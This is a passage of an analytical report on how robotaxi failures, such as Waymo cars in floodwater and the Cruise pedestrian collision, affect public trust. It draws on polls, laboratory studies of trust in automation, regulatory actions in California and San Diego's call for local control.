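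Companies don't report the successes either, which is just as much of a problem. An official can't calculate a miss rate from 11 failures without knowing how many floods, closed lanes and dark signals the cars met. Eleven failures would be a dreadful record over 20 encounters but might be better than any human driver's over 20,000. For each type of hazard, companies could report the number of encounters, alarms, misses and false alarms. They would have to estimate the misses, since a monitor can't count what it didn't detect, but the DMV could check the estimates against police records, passenger complaints and reviews of sampled footage.

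## How visible failures affect public trust

Videos of failures, such as a robotaxi standing in floodwater, reach many more people than recall reports do. The evidence that they damage public trust is not clear-cut, partly because "trust" can mean four different things. A person may believe the cars are safe, be willing to ride in one, or actually use one, and officials may allow a company to operate. In 2026 these did not move together. Waymo's California ridership reached a record in September, although most Americans had told pollsters earlier in the year that they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. In November, the state barred the company from its freeways.

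### What people tell pollsters

In a YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults on 29 August 2025, 22% said they would trust a driverless taxi "a great deal" or "a fair amount", while 74% said they had little or no trust. If cost and convenience were equal, 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% would choose a driverless one. 29% would feel comfortable only in good weather, and 11% would feel comfortable in any conditions.

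Willingness to ride in a driverless car is about as low. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% "somewhat", and 7% "very" or "extremely". The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

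JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,898 vehicle owners. Its confidence index, which combines comfort and interest in buying, was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024. Of the owners, 60% worried about personal safety, 58% about how the vehicles handle emergencies, and 51% about conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic. Only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with driverless semi-trucks.

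These surveys predate the Atlanta floods in May and the freeway recalls, so they can't measure the effect of either. The evidence from later in the year is thinner. In June, Ardary (2026) reported on a poll in which Texans supported autonomous vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards. In October, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggested that Americans may be warming to the cars.

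YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* is more useful because it measures two attitudes to the same company separately. During 2026, people's general impression of Waymo got worse, but more of them said they would consider using it. A run of bad news could explain the worse impression, and wider availability could explain the increased interest. Advertising may also have increased interest, since Waymo launched its first national brand campaign in June, according to MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026).

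### Opinion before and after an incident

The best test of whether incidents change opinion is to ask people the same question before and after one. The motoring association AAA has asked US drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear was falling in January 2018. That March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system. When AAA asked again, the share who were afraid had risen from 63% to 73% (*American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, Insurance Journal, 2018).

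The Cruise collision of October 2023 provides a second test, and the result was different.

| Measure | Before | Incident | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, drivers afraid to ride | 63%, late 2017 | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 | 73%, April 2018 |
| AAA, drivers afraid to ride | 68%, early 2023 | Cruise collision, October 2023 | 66%, early 2024 |
| JD Power confidence index | 37, 2023 | Cruise collision, October 2023 | 39, 2024 |

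The 10-point rise in fear in 2018 is probably too large to be chance. If each survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin on the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Neither national measure got worse after the Cruise collision, one of the most damaging incidents in the industry's history. However, the surveys could have missed a small or brief effect, and opinion may have changed more in San Francisco than nationally.

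The biggest recent rise in AAA's figures for fear of self-driving cars was from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reported that the company's own index had fallen five points since 2021. It was published two days after the Cruise collision, but its data were collected before the crash. No single crash obviously explains these changes. Fear fell to 61% in January 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). But Kelley Blue Book gives that survey's margin of error as 4.4 points, so the five-point fall from 2024 could be chance.

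A longer series gives indirect support to the idea that incidents affect trust. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a survey each summer of about 2,000 licensed drivers who say they have at least some understanding of automation. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 to prevent crashes fell over the period, as did comfort with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars. Comfort with automated trains and subways rose, so people had not turned against automation in general. The researchers suggest that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes may have contributed to the declines, but they did not test this. In 2019, AAA suggested that lasting fear might come from attention to incidents or from fear of the unknown (Insurance Journal, 2019).

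### Why ridership can rise while trust stays low

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This followed the May floods and the June recall over construction zones. Ridership had been sluggish over the summer, possibly because the incidents put riders off, but Waymo had also suspended freeway trips for over a month, and demand can vary with the season.

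Ridership can reach a record like this even when many people distrust the cars, because a service needs only a small share of the public to ride. If the average rider took four trips that month, the total would come from about 380,000 people, roughly 1% of California's population. Ridership also depends on price, fleet size and where the cars run, so a company can gain rides by opening in new areas even if nobody's opinion of the cars changes.

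People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Of the 7% who had ridden in one, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew found a similar gap, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders very or extremely comfortable.

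Some of this gap must come from who chooses to ride, because people who were already comfortable are more likely to book a trip. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated than average, and all of these go with greater comfort. Even if riding were the whole cause, it would change national opinion slowly. Tripling the share of riders from 7% to 21% would bring overall comfort to

0.21 × 72% + 0.79 × 21% ≈ 32%

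compared with about 25% now.

Living near robotaxis doesn't seem to make people more fearful of them, although it gives them more chances to see mistakes. JD Power (2024) found confidence of 76% among riders, 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, and 20% in the general population. Companies may have chosen cities where people already liked new technology, so the survey doesn't show that seeing the cars builds confidence. But it is evidence against the idea that residents lose trust with each mistake they see.

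Exposure to robotaxis affects which faults people complain about. In July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in or seen a robotaxi. Those who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned abrupt, unnecessary stops as well as collisions. Needless stops can therefore lose a company public support as well as time.

### Experiments on machine mistakes

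Experiments can isolate the effect of seeing an error, which surveys can't. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. Participants first saw predictions made by a statistical model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether their earnings would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

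The kind of mistake also affects trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for finding targets in images. *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* reports that people lost more trust in an aid that failed on easy images than in one that failed only on hard images. Those who saw the aid fail on easy images also rejected its advice on hard ones, where they needed it most. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. These were laboratory tasks with no physical danger, but the result may well apply to a car that drives into water any driver would have noticed.

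The findings on blame are mixed. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu describe five experiments in which 1,267 participants read short accounts of crashes. Participants rated the same crash as more severe when a self-driving vehicle was involved, even if the vehicle hadn't caused it. But in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared control and only one made an error, people blamed that one more. When both made errors, people put less of the blame on the machine. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, so its operator may face more of it. Both studies used hypothetical crashes, and neither tested reactions to a stranded or obstructive car.

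### How much safer a machine has to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China to accept or reject various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving vehicles and some for human drivers. They estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. The risk would have to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk to be broadly acceptable, meaning that half the respondents would accept it.

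According to Waymo's published figures, its cars have about one-sixth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers and about one-twentieth as many serious ones. They would meet the lower standard but not the higher one. This comparison is rough, because people in China answering questions about hypothetical risks may not respond the way Americans do to a real service.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and attributed the high level of safety people demand from autonomous vehicles partly to their belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they have half as many crashes as the average driver will consider a car that has 30% fewer less safe than their own driving. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that this illusion is delaying a technology that could save tens of thousands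 of lives a year.

### Whether explanations or requests for help restore trust

In *The More You Know* (2020), Kraus and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust fell when the car malfunctioned, and in one of their two studies it also fell when the car asked the person to take over. In both cases it recovered as the drive went on without further trouble. People who had received more information about the system did not lose trust after a malfunction.

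The timing of a car's explanations seems to affect trust. *Look who's talking now* (Du et al., 2019) tested 32 people in a simulator. Their trust was higher when the car explained an action before taking it, but explaining afterwards had no such benefit.

These results suggest that a robotaxi should tell its passenger about a problem early, for example that it has detected water and is asking for help. They are weaker evidence about the public, because the simulator drivers saw the car work properly again after its mistake, while someone who watches a ten-second video usually sees only the mistake. A company statement published two days later is also much closer to an explanation given after the event than to one given before it.

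People may want control more than explanations. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Three-quarters of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over from the car if something went wrong. A robotaxi company can't safely let every passenger drive. A button that makes the car pull over might provide some of the same reassurance, but that is still a guess.

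### Why a car in floodwater may outweigh a statistic

A car in floodwater has several features that could make it more persuasive than a crash rate. The evidence for each is incomplete.

| Feature | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Someone films it | Footage of the November traffic break spread widely before California announced its freeway ban | That watching such a video makes people less willing to ride |
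| Any driver can recognise the mistake | In the laboratory, failures on easy tasks cost more trust than failures on hard ones | That the same is true of robotaxis |
| It gets in other people's way | Critics in Phoenix and San Francisco mentioned needless stops, and city officials cite blocked emergency crews | That people mind being blocked more than they value fewer crashes |

The last feature may matter most politically. A passenger who gets stuck chose to use the service, but the driver delayed behind them gets nothing from it. People who benefit from a reduction in crashes also can't see that benefit, because nobody knows which crash they avoided. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment in which some people watch a flooded robotaxi, others see the crash figures, and a third group sees both. Researchers would then need to check weeks later whether anyone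 had changed their behaviour.

### Cruise: the collision and the disclosure

Officials can react much more strongly than the public. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite the city's objections. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stalled in one neighbourhood and blocked traffic. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, but the company kept its permits.

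The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise showed it the day after the collision ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Its lawyers later concluded that staff had meant to play all of it, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had also decided to rely on the video and did not point out the dragging.

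The DMV cited both the collision and Cruise's disclosure, so their effects are hard to separate. The collision was serious enough to justify at least a temporary suspension, but the later penalties concerned what Cruise told officials. The company paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete information, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

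These sums were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing time and officials' confidence hurt Cruise more. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The collision therefore did not close Cruise directly, but it probably led to a long interruption, which the company might have shortened by describing the dragging clearly on the first day.

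Waymo's experience is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it. The company has had many visible failures and has filed recalls over several, yet it has kept its permission to drive on California's city streets. But none of those failures involved dragging an injured person, and Waymo has a stronger safety record to show officials. Its freeway ban also shows that disclosure isn't enough when the same failure returns after a repair.

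### San Diego's request for local control

On 14 September 2026, San Diego's council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The headline of Giraudet (2026), *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, overstates the measure, which does not give the city that control because the state issues the permits. A 2024 bill that would have given California cities this power failed.

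*San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) connects the council's vote with recent headlines about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Jobs mattered too. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that transport workers and labour leaders were due to join two council members at an event on the day of the vote. HealthDay (2026) describes a University of California San Diego analysis of a 2021 national survey of 4,631 adults, in which most people worried about job losses and many expected greater inequality.

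The freeway ban and the car stranded on San Diego's trolley tracks came two months after the vote, so they can't have caused it, but they gave supporters a new argument. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials renewed the call for local control after both events.

Record ridership may not weaken public demand for local control over driverless cars, since people who like riding in them can still want the city to be able to keep them away from a fire station. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four adults wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were about as likely to want this as those who hadn't.

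### Does the attention distort or reveal?

Part of the argument that attention to odd incidents misleads the public rests on the number of trips. Waymo reported more than 450,000 trips a week in January 2026, or over 23 million a year. If one trip in a million produced an embarrassing mistake, there would still be about 23 a year, enough for a new video roughly every two weeks. If mistakes were ten times as common, news outlets might still show only the 23 most striking, so viewers can't judge from the videos whether the cars are improving. People who avoid robotaxis because of the videos may instead travel with human drivers who crash more often, at least on the city streets where the evidence for this comparison is strong.

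A single video is good evidence that a failure can happen, even though it is poor evidence of how often it does. The San Antonio accident showed that a car could detect floodwater and still drive into it, which nobody could have learned from the crash rate. A failure that recurs after a repair is even more informative.

People's worries also match the gaps in the record fairly well. JD Power's respondents were concerned about emergencies and difficult conditions, and many in YouGov's poll would ride only in good weather. Waymo's cars have had trouble in these situations, and its published crash rates provide little reassurance about them. This part of the public's distrust seems reasonable, though some of the rest is surely exaggerated.

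Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with JD Power on the index, argues that companies need to earn trust through transparent performance data and clear accountability, as well as better engineering. The surveys don't test whether publishing more data would raise trust. Publishing it could lower trust at first if the figures revealed more misses than people expected, but it would also let people compare a case where a car drove into floodwater with the cases where other cars avoided it.
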